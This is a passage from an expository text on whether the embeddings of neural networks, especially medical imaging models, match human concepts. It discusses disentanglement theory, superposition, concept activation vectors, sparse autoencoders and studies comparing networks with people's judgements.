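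Adam's updates depend on the axes, but separate training runs still don't arrive at the same ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model that is tiny by current standards. A tool for extracting features from one copy did worse on another than a constant guess. After a single rotation of the second copy's embeddings, it worked almost as well as on the first. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. If the units of both copies had matched human concepts, the rotation should mostly have reordered the units, so at least one copy of each pair probably had units that matched no particular concept. Larger language models and networks for tissue images may behave differently.

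### What unlabelled data leave open

Fat and inflammation vary from patient to patient, so an algorithm might find the right axes without labels by identifying the two as separate sources of variation. Researchers call this disentanglement, meaning that each number in the embedding carries information about at most one underlying factor.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary data. Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent factors from which some process generates images. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $h$ such that $h(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although

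$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Changing any one of the old factors therefore changes all of the new ones.

The rotation from the liver example shows why. If fat $f$ and inflammation $i$ were independent and each followed a standard bell curve, then so would $u_1$ and $u_2$. Slides produced by varying $f$ and $i$ would have the same distribution as slides produced by varying $u_1$ and $u_2$. An algorithm that receives only slides must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one, however many slides it receives. The same argument covers factors with other distributions, because one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and undo the stretching.

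The theorem assumes that the algorithm has no information about how factors produce images. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the factors may still be possible in practice, because real data have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some methods may naturally recover the true factors rather than a mixture of them.

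Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 networks on seven collections of pictures whose factors they knew, such as the shape and position of a simple figure. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used in training. Some networks scored well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. This problem is a more practical worry than the theorem because it arose on pictures far simpler than a tissue slide.

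*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) shows that a second observed variable, such as the time of a recording, can provide enough extra information to settle the question. Suppose that fat and inflammation are independent among both non-drinkers and heavy drinkers, and that both have variance 1, except that fat has variance 4 among heavy drinkers. The mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ are uncorrelated in the first group, but in the second their covariance is $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$. An algorithm that is given each person's group can therefore reject the mixtures. The example depends on the independence within each group, which is doubtful for a disease that combines fat and inflammation.

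Interventions can also identify hidden factors. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), earlier work on linear models showed that one perfect intervention per factor is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. A perfect intervention sets a factor regardless of what normally causes it. Engineers can do this in a simulator, but nobody can add fat to a patient's liver while holding everything else fixed.

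Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a network trained to classify with ordinary labels recovers the true factors up to a linear transformation, if the data come from a particular kind of process. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a similar account of language models, which would explain why the difference between the embeddings of "man" and "woman" resembles that between "king" and "queen". These results are encouraging because a person with labelled examples of a concept can then hope to find it with a weighted sum of the network's units. But the linear transformation could be a 45-degree rotation, so single units may still be mixtures of factors. *DSReg* (2026) observes that every method that recovers individual factors relies on structure from outside the embedding's training objective.

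Some concepts may be recoverable only in groups. In experiments in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), an algorithm that learned by comparing different classes of data separated a few concepts from the rest but not from one another. These theorems also all concern the factors that generated the data, and a method could recover every factor perfectly without producing concepts that any pathologist would recognise.

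### More features than dimensions

If a network uses more features than it has units, no rotation can give each feature a unit of its own. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They studied it in a very small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

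In a simplified version of the pentagon, five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, the readings for features 1 to 5 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative numbers to zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the sum of their directions points toward feature 2, and the same procedure leaves only feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, any given pair occurs together in only 1% of cases, so the error is rare enough to be tolerable.

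The number of nearly perpendicular directions an embedding can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. In 1,536 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. A liver network could therefore have one direction for Mallory-Denk bodies and another for a rare staining fault, both using many of the same units. A pathologist who inspected one of these units would find it active for unrelated reasons.

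Superposition can also coexist with missing concepts. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses the same toy network with equally important features. Depending on the data and the width of the network, the represented features may not overlap, they may overlap while other features have no direction at all, or all the features may be represented with overlap.

The argument depends on features being rare and on the network representing them as directions. Elhage and colleagues say they don't know how much of the toy network's behaviour carries over to real networks. Sparse autoencoders use the rarity of features to decompose embeddings, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that several different decompositions can fit about equally well, so knowing that features are rare isn't enough to identify them.

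### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

The arguments so far allow that a network might use human concepts in scrambled form. It might also use patterns for which people have no concept because they cannot perceive them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image $x$. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

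$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Standard training favors useful features whether or not they are robust, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts "cat" equally well.

Their experiment tested whether such patterns exist in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and altered it imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They labelled the result "cat" and repeated this for the whole training set, choosing the wrong class at random each time. To a person, the new labels looked mistaken. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly,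 compared with 95.3% after training on the original pictures and about 10% by guessing.

Because visible features might have leaked into the altered pictures and helped a little, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which the wrong class depended on the true one, so that all dogs, say, became "cats". A network that relied on visible features would now label ordinary dogs as cats and do very badly. The new network still got 43.7% right, and 64.4% on a simplified version of ImageNet.

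Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This seems right for the part of a prediction that depends on those features. A heatmap smoothed until it shows a dog's ears may make sense to a reader but leave out much of what the network used. But the experiment does not measure how large that part is in a network trained on ordinary pictures, which also contain features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

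Researchers disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features of the images at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that interference between overlapping directions may be a major cause of a network's sensitivity to tiny changes. In toy networks, they could change robustness by changing superposition, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image network, training for robustness also changed superposition. If they are right, some of the sensitivity comes from how the network stores features rather than from patterns in the images. But interference alone does not obviously explain why a new network could learn to recognise ordinary photographs by training on the altered ones.

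A feature can also be unnamed without being imperceptible. A pathologist might learn to recognise the visible but still unnamed signs that networks use to predict a tumour's molecular properties, though she cannot learn to see a pattern that tiny pixel changes erase.

### Transferring a name

Marconato and colleagues use an imagined game to define exactly when an embedding matches human concepts. A person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's numbers. She turns the "fat" knob and watches the display. If she can work out which number corresponds to fat, she can give that number the same name.

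Write $G_i$ for the factors that the knobs control and $M_j$ for the machine's numbers. Disentanglement requires that each $M_j$ has some factor $G_i$ that shields it from all the others:

$$p(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i)) = p(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i,\, G_{-i} = g_{-i})),$$

for all values, where $G_{-i}$ stands for the remaining factors. As long as the fat knob stays put, turning the others must not move the number for fat. The rotated embedding fails at once, since turning inflammation moves both units.

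Concept alignment requires more. Each number must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the factor that belongs to number $j$, $N_j$ is random noise, and the average of $\mu_j$ must always rise or always fall as the factor increases.

Suppose a number depends only on fat, and is 7 for livers with less than 10% fat, 2 for those with between 10% and 20%, and 9 for those with between 20% and 30%. This number is perfectly disentangled, but a pathologist who had named it "fat" could not predict how it would change with more fat, and an explanation such as "high fat score" would mislead her. A number that measured the distance from 30% fat would be even worse, because it would be the same for livers with 20% and 40% fat.

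The definition extends to groups of numbers. A machine may store a position as an angle and a distance while a person thinks in terms of left and up, which is fine if the person can follow the conversion. The definition also covers concepts that affect each other. Somebody who heats a piece of metal expects its colour to change, so the machine's number for colour should change when she changes the temperature. But Marconato and colleagues note that both numbers may track the metal correctly even if the machine's own model contains no link between them. If a user then changes the machine's temperature value directly, its colour value stays the same.

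Concept leakage is a failure of alignment in these terms. Imagine a network that has learned to report the shape and size of a figure from pictures in which the figure was always in the centre. The figure now appears near the edges, and a classifier has to decide from shape and size alone whether it is closer to the top right or the bottom left. Neither concept contains the answer, so the classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the reported "shape" must also vary with position. Marconato and colleagues measure leakage as the gain in the best achievable log-likelihood,

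$$\Lambda = \max_{q}\, \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid M)] - \max_{r}\, \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)],$$

where $Y$ is a label that depends only on factors that the concepts in $M$ should ignore. They prove that $\Lambda$ is zero if $M$ contains no information about those factors. An aligned set of concepts therefore cannot leak, whereas concepts that agree well with human annotations on familiar pictures may.

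This is a demanding standard, but Marconato and colleagues accept that approximate alignment is often enough, as it is between people. Alignment also does not guarantee understanding, because a reader can be tired or overloaded. Checking for alignment is the harder problem, because the game requires knobs to turn and a hospital has only slides and annotations. Finding the right correspondence between an aligned embedding and ten yes-or-no concepts takes a number of annotated examples proportional to ten, but if the concepts relate to the embedding in an arbitrary way, it may take up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

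### When a hidden concept pulls against known ones

Even if a machine's version of each known concept is good, the relationships between them may look wrong because a concept is missing from the expert's list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. On a globe of radius 1, at depth $d$ below the surface and at an angle $\theta$ from the North Pole, the distances along the sphere at that depth are

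$$C_1 = (1-d)\,\theta, \qquad C_2 = (1-d)(\pi - \theta).$$

At a fixed depth, moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other. But a traveller who descends gets closer to both, which makes no sense to somebody without the concept of depth.

To detect such cases in a network, Parisini and colleagues represent two known concepts, $r$ and $l$, and a feature $j$ that the network developed without labels as directions in the embedding. They compute a similarity between −1 and 1 for each pair: $Z_{rl}$ for the two known concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ for each of these with the unlabelled feature. The triplet is frustrated if

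$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj}).$$

For the traveller, the two distances are negatively related to each other, so the left side is negative. Depth is negatively related to both distances, so the product on the right is positive, which suggests that the distances should increase together.

A frustrated triplet is a hint that a concept may be missing. The paper describes frustration as a contradiction, which is too strong. For example, the shares of fat, protein and carbohydrate in a diet add up to 100%, so each tends to fall when another rises. All three similarities could then be negative, which would make the triplet frustrated, but nobody finds this puzzling. Somebody still has to judge whether adding a concept would improve anyone's understanding.

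The outcome also depends on how one measures similarity. Ordinary geometry uses $q^\top d$ for two directions $q$ and $d$, and many differences it registers have no effect on the prediction. Parisini and colleagues use $q^\top \bar{F} d$ instead, where $\bar{F}$ is the average of

$$p(1-p)\, g\, g^\top$$

over inputs near the decision boundary. Here $p$ is the probability that a separate, unconstrained network assigns to one of the two answers, and $g$ is the gradient of its score before conversion to a probability. Directions therefore count to the extent that they move the prediction, and inputs count most when the network is undecided. The averaging is essential. With only one input, every similarity would be exactly 1 or −1 (or undefined), the signs would always agree, and frustration could never appear.

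They first tested the measure on the traveller's world. Networks had to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, using the two polar distances as known concepts. In 50 simulations of each kind, frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one by the task-weighted measure ($p = 0.0054$). The difference was not significant under ordinary geometry ($p = 0.118$), though this does not show that there was none. Across 600 further artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of networks restricted to the known concepts. The accuracy of unrestricted networks did not differ significantly between datasets where the hidden concept opposed the pattern among the known ones and datasets where it reinforced that pattern.

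A formula that Parisini and colleagues derive for bell-curve data with linear relationships shows where the loss comes from. Take one known and one hidden concept that matter equally to the task. If the known concept has variance 1, as does the part of the hidden one that the known one cannot predict, and their covariance is $c$, the best accuracy from the known concept alone is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan|1+c|.$$

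This is 75% if the two concepts are unrelated, 81% if $c = 0.5$ and 65% if $c = -0.5$. The hidden concept varies equally in the last two cases, but when $c = -0.5$ it cancels part of the known concept's effect.

The tests on real data used photographs of gulls and terns and 28,000 news headlines. For the headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which oppose each other, and the hidden one was emotional intensity, which rises with both. Parisini and colleagues trained one network with the first two concepts and another with all three. Adding intensity reduced the frustration between the first two, and adding a wing pattern did the same for the birds. Both results had $p = 0.0488$, from ten overlapping splits of the data, so they are barely significant even ignoring the overlap. The researchers had also chosen triplets they knew to be frustrated. The tests show that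 the measure can fall when somebody supplies the missing concept, but finding a concept nobody has thought of would be a much harder test.

### Unguaranteed matches

None of these arguments shows that a match never occurs. Rotating an embedding produces an equally accurate network with scrambled units, but this doesn't show how often training produces such a network. The theorem on disentanglement rules out a method that works on all data, but a method could still work on liver biopsies. Clear matches also occur in practice. Elhage and colleagues point to units that respond to curves in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1, and similar units turn up in other networks.

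A match is possible but not guaranteed, so finding out whether a network's concept of fat matches a pathologist's requires examining that network, and possibly examining it again after retraining.

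## Measurements on trained networks

### The odd one out

Psychologists often use the odd-one-out task to study how people organise concepts. A participant looks at three pictures, say of a lizard, a fern and a dog, and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the fern has probably grouped the other two as animals, without having to name the concept.

Researchers can run the same task on a network's embedding. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the embeddings of two pictures, a common measure of their similarity is

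$$S_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j.$$

The two pictures with the highest similarity form a pair, and the third is the odd one out. An embedding unrelated to human concepts would agree with people about one time in three.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, made this comparison with three kinds of triplets: some with pictures from broadly different categories, some with pictures from one category, and some that tested where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often image networks picked the same odd one out as most people, before and after fine-tuning on human-like choices.

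| Triplets | Original networks | Fine-tuned networks | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original networks did best at category boundaries, which resemble the classification tasks that several of them had been built for. They did worst at broad distinctions, where one classifier barely beat guessing. In that classifier's embedding, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. (The fine-tuned networks can exceed the agreement among people because the reference is the majority's choice, which is less erratic than any one person's.)

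An invented example shows how an embedding can contain the right concept and still give the wrong answer. The first axis measures green, scaly texture and the second measures how animal-like something is. The lizard is at (3, 1), the fern at (3, 0) and the dog at (0, 2). The similarity is 9 for lizard and fern, 2 for lizard and dog, and 0 for fern and dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Dividing the first axis by three and multiplying the second by three changes the similarities to 1, 18 and 0, which makes the fern the odd one out. The embedding contains the same information as before but gives more weight to being an animal.

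Muttenthaler and colleagues began with a correction of this kind. They fitted a transformation, $x' = Wx + b$, of one large image network's embedding to 4.7 million human choices. The transformed embedding agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, and because people are inconsistent, no method could have got much beyond 66.7%. Since $Wx + b$ can't add information about a picture, the network must already have contained most of what it needed to group objects as people do. They then used the transformed embedding to label ten million new triplets and fine-tuned the other networks on them. The fine-tuned networks also improved on 32 of 40 tests of classifying pictures from a single example per class.

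But two embeddings can lead to the same choices for different reasons. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices from its embedding and compared them with the 4.7 million human choices. To predict each set of choices, they gave every object a non-negative score on each of a small number of dimensions, 70 for the network and 68 for people. Raters judged that most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. More of the network's dimensions than of the human ones concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

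Many of the network's dimensions looked convincing on their own. People could label them from the pictures that scored highest, heatmaps marked sensible parts of those pictures, and artificial images generated to score high on a dimension seemed to fit its label. The researchers saw the discrepancies only when they matched the network's dimensions with the human ones. The paper's 2024 preprint reports correlations of up to 0.80 for the best-matched dimensions and 0.55 for the similarities overall. Some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Anyone who had named the dimension after its top pictures would have been wrong about these, and a pathologist who names a feature after ten striking tiles runs the same risk.

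### Similar X-rays

Everyday objects are an easy case, because networks are trained on millions of photographs of them. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tried a version of the task with chest X-rays. For each of 300 sets of three, a radiologist decided which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a reference, so guessing would match the radiologist half the time. The embeddings of 18 public models agreed with the radiologist in 43% to 51% of cases, and none was significantly above chance. A second radiologist judged 100 of the sets and made the same choice as the first in 73. The task is therefore difficult and partly subjective, but radiologists share some notion of similarity that the distances in these embeddings do not reflect.

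The embeddings do contain clinical concepts to some extent. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the same embeddings for 14 findings, such as fluid around the lung. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a random X-ray with the finding gets a higher score than a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.79. But the distance between two embeddings adds up differences along all directions, and most of these may have nothing to do with disease. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did not fit a transformation to the radiologists' choices, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did for objects, and with only 300 choices it would have been hard to do so reliably.

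For written reports, even whether a model gets better or worse depends on which human judgement it is compared with. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) adapted a general text model to radiology. This raised the rank correlation between the similarity of two reports and the number of clinically significant errors from 0.21 to 0.34, but on a different benchmark it lowered the correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 0.43 to 0.25.

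### Agreement between networks

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that embeddings become more similar as networks grow, even between different kinds of data such as images and text, and that this suggests they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is about networks, but if all large networks arrived at the same embedding, one explanation would be that there is a single good way to represent the world, and people might then have found it too.

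Whether different networks develop similar embeddings depends on the measure of similarity. Global measures compare the distances between all pictures, whereas local ones check whether a picture has the same nearest neighbours in both embeddings. Both can rise merely because networks get wider or deeper. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, report that after correcting for such effects, neighbour overlap still grows with network size, but the growth in a common global measure mostly disappears. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore warns that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation.

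The overlap can also grow but remain small. *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025) found substantial global similarity between pathology models, but neighbour scores below 0.2 on average. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) checked whether tiles far apart in one of six models are also far apart in the others. The model that agreed best with the rest had an average correlation of 0.52. For chest X-rays, any two of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' 18 public models shared, on average, fewer than one (0.9) of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. An untrained network with random weights shared 0.4 with them.

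Researchers trained 101 networks to find out what makes their embeddings agree. Training on diagnostic labels produced the least agreement, although one might expect such labels to lead networks to the same clinical concepts. Pairs of chest X-ray networks trained on the same labels, differing only in the random numbers used in training, shared 6% to 10% of their nearest neighbours. Pairs trained with other objectives, such as matching different crops of one image, shared 41% to 80%. A plausible reason is that a network trained on labels only has to separate X-rays with a finding from those without it, so the rest of its embedding depends on chance.

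Even so, different embeddings can contain much the same information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted a linear mapping from one public model's embedding to another's on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays. Classifiers for the 14 findings kept 98.7% of their original AUROC when moved to a new model through this mapping. Classifiers moved without the mapping, which was possible only where the two embeddings had the same length, did no better than chance. Both embeddings contained the findings, but along different directions, which fits the theorems that guarantee recovery of factors only up to a linear transformation. The result is also useful for hospitals, because the work of finding which direction in a model corresponds to fluid around the lung need not be lost when the model is replaced.

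When pictures show everyday objects, the dimensions that more networks share do tend to match human concepts better. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke the embeddings of 162 networks into 50 dimensions each and measured how regularly each dimension recurs in the other networks. They showed people the top pictures for about a thousand of these dimensions. People found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The more widely shared half of a network's dimensions also predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half, but both figures are low given that chance is 33%. *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, which examined more than 200,000 dimensions, also found some that recur in networks of very different design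 and encode meaning as well as simple image statistics.

A dimension that many networks share is thus a good candidate for one that a person can name. But Mahner, Lam and colleagues found that widely shared dimensions contribute no more to a network's similarities than idiosyncratic ones do, so a list of the nameable dimensions would leave out a large part of the embedding. They acknowledge that their networks were mostly built for tasks people care about, and that their pictures show everyday objects. Some of the agreement may come from this selection.

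In medicine, networks may agree for reasons that have little to do with disease. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues examined why the public models agree on the neighbours of some X-rays more than others. The dataset an X-ray came from accounted by itself for 48% of the variation in agreement, and the 14 findings for 10%.

### Directions for named concepts

Instead of interpreting an embedding's own axes, a researcher can choose a concept and look for a direction that corresponds to it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a widely used method for this in 2018, the concept activation vector. For ballooned liver cells, a pathologist would first collect tiles that contain them and tiles that don't. The researcher computes the embedding $z$ of each tile and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The boundary of this classifier consists of the points where $w^\top z + b = 0$. The concept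 activation vector is the direction at right angles to it, scaled to length 1:

$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The second half of the method tests whether the network's output is sensitive to this direction. Let $h(z)$ be the score for steatohepatitis that the remaining layers compute from the embedding. If we move $z$ a tiny step $\varepsilon$ along $v$, the score changes at the rate

$$D(z) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(z + \varepsilon v) - h(z)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(z)^\top v.$$

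Kim and colleagues' summary score is the share of images in a class for which $D(z)$ is positive. If $D(z)$ is positive for 83 of 100 biopsies with steatohepatitis, the score is 0.83. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, so users repeat the procedure with random images in place of the concept examples and check whether the scores differ.

One of the original applications was to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. For mild disease, the score was high for a sign more typical of the next grade up, which was consistent with the fact that the network often graded mild cases too severely. A specialist can understand a result like this without knowing about embeddings.

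The summary score ignores the size of $D(z)$, so a concept that barely affects any diagnosis can score 1.0 if its effect always has the same sign.

A less obvious problem is that $v$, a good direction for detecting the concept, may differ from the direction in which the embedding moves when the concept changes. Suppose the first number in an embedding is ballooning plus depth of stain, $z_1 = c + s$, and the second is depth of stain alone, $z_2 = s$. If the stain varies widely, the best way to detect ballooning is to subtract the second number from the first, so $v$ points along $(1, -1)$. Let the network's score be $h = z_1 + 2z_2$. A step along $(1, -1)$ changes this score by $1 - 2 = -1$, so $D(z)$ is negative for every tile and the summary score is 0. But $h$ also equals $c + 3s$, so more ballooning always raises the network's score, and the explanation has the wrong sign even though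 the classifier detects ballooning perfectly.

A direction can also be no better than the examples used to fit it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared public dataset labels for 480 chest X-rays with a radiologist's judgements of whether one named finding was present. The labels matched the radiologist's judgements in 74% of cases, about as often as two radiologists agreed with each other. A direction fitted to such labels represents the labelling procedure at least as much as any one doctor's concept.

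Some expert concepts are also much easier to read from an embedding than others. On 50,000 bedside X-rays from Aachen, linear classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.77 for whether a finding was present, but only 0.66 for whether it was more than mild. The best four models reached about 0.9 for which side of the chest the finding was on, while models trained only on ordinary photographs stayed below 0.7. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured how far each abnormal X-ray was from the average normal one. This distance increased with severity, but the average correlation was only 0.09, so it would be almost useless to a radiologist who reasonably expected worse disease to lie farther from normal.

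One can also start from the network's own features and look for human concepts that fit them, as the Toronto study of tissue tiles did. According to Holzinger, the features correlated both with individual tissue structures and with the way people organise tissue types into related categories. The second result is more interesting because a network could recognise each tissue type without placing related types close together. However, at the usual 5% threshold, without correcting for multiple comparisons, about 26 of 512 features would appear by chance to correlate with a structure that none of them tracks.

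### Sparse autoencoders

A concept activation vector can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, searches for features without such a list. It assumes that the embedding stores rare features in superposition. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, used a standard version on slides of prostate cancer. It converts an embedding $z$ of 768 numbers into a list $h$ of 3,840 features, and then back into an approximate embedding $\hat z$:

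$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(z - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d h + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert \hat z - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the features, none of which can be negative, so it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the embedding, and the reconstruction describes a tile as a sum of a few of these directions. The formula doesn't refer to human concepts, but researchers hope that rarely active features will each have one meaning.

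Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tested this hope on 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They trained sparse autoencoders of a somewhat different design on the embeddings of two foundation models, BiomedParse (trained on biomedical images) and DINOv3 (trained on general images). As a control, they included a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

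The headline result is that ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance at recognising anatomy. This figure is inflated because it includes performance that chance alone would give. The full embedding had an AUROC of 0.907, so the ten features reached about 0.80. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which would count as recovering 55%. If we count only the part above chance, the ten features recovered roughly 73%. This is still impressive for ten of the 1,536 numbers that BiomedParse produces, but it leaves more than a quarter of the above-chance performance unaccounted for.

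Sparse autoencoders reproduced up to 91.5% of the variation in the random network's embeddings, compared with 94.1% for the real BiomedParse. But the random network's features recognised anatomy with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65, while the best settings for the real models reached about 0.82 to 0.85. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether the features mean anything. Similarly, DINOv3's reconstructions were worse than BiomedParse's, but its features were more consistently tied to particular organs, even though it is not a medical model.

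Wesp and colleagues named the features using MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text. For each of the 100 features that looked most consistent, MedGemma received five images that strongly activated the feature and information such as the scan type and the organs shown, then wrote a description. A separate run of MedGemma received the same images and picked the best of five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It picked the right one for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

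These are decent results, but the test was fairly easy. The wrong descriptions came from other features at random, so a description that got the organ right and the details wrong could often have won. The second run also judged the same images that the first had used to write the description. A better test would give someone a description and new images, and ask which of them activate the feature. A feature would have to pass such a test to count as a concept in the sense of something people can recognise in new cases. No clinician wrote or judged the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues call for expert evaluation. The scans also showed normal anatomy, so the study did not test whether the features would separate one disease from another.

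The feature descriptions were tested in a search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient. A language model chose the features whose descriptions matched the request, and the search returned the images in which those features were active. With DINOv3, it returned abdominal CT scans. With BiomedParse, which had no feature specific to abdominal CT scans, it returned images of the chest.

A second round of training may not find the same features, even if the first set fits well, because other decompositions may fit just as well. A pathologist who had learned the names of the first set would not want to start again. The underlying model may change too, and the X-ray networks that differed only in their random numbers suggest how much this can matter. Anyone who wants to show doctors named features should probably repeat the training several times and keep the features that recur.

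### Scanners and hospitals

Embeddings contain some information that is of no interest to a doctor. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings of X-rays from 79 American sites. The classifiers identified the maker of the scanner, out of 15, with 86% accuracy, compared with 32% for always naming the most common maker. They identified the institution, out of 37, with 47% accuracy, compared with 20% for always naming the most common one. Hospitals also differ in their patients, so equipment may not fully explain the second result.

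Digital pathology slides also carry signatures of the hospital they came from, as Howard and colleagues described in 2021. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. This information is dangerous when it happens to predict the answer, as it did for the pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a device from the emergency room. If one hospital treats the most aggressive cancers, a network can score well by recognising the hospital, and then fail elsewhere.

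Witte and colleagues tried to find and remove such traces with their sparse autoencoder. They had about 8,000 prostate tissue samples that had each been imaged with two scanners, so the biology was the same in both sets of images. They trained a linear classifier on the 3,840 features to tell the scanners apart, and used its largest weights to identify the features most specific to one scanner. Some of these features responded to the empty background of the slide, which suggests that they were picking up something other than tissue. The researchers then set the scanner-specific features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

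The features that mattered for predicting relapse were mostly different from those that identified the scanner, so the autoencoder had partly separated the two kinds of information. The practical gains were small. On images from the two familiar scanners, the AUROC was 0.684 with the original embedding, 0.693 with all the sparse features and 0.696 with 256 scanner features removed. On four unfamiliar kinds of preparation, such as thinner or thicker slices, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features worked best, raising the average from 0.614 to 0.622. For thin slices, the original embedding was still better.

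Just 340 features matched or slightly outperformed the whole embedding. Most of the others may have been irrelevant or harmful for this task. Alternatively, many features may carry overlapping information, so that thousands must be removed to eliminate information about the scanner. In that case, inspecting a short list of suspicious features and switching them off would probably not be enough.

### Present in the embedding, used in the answer

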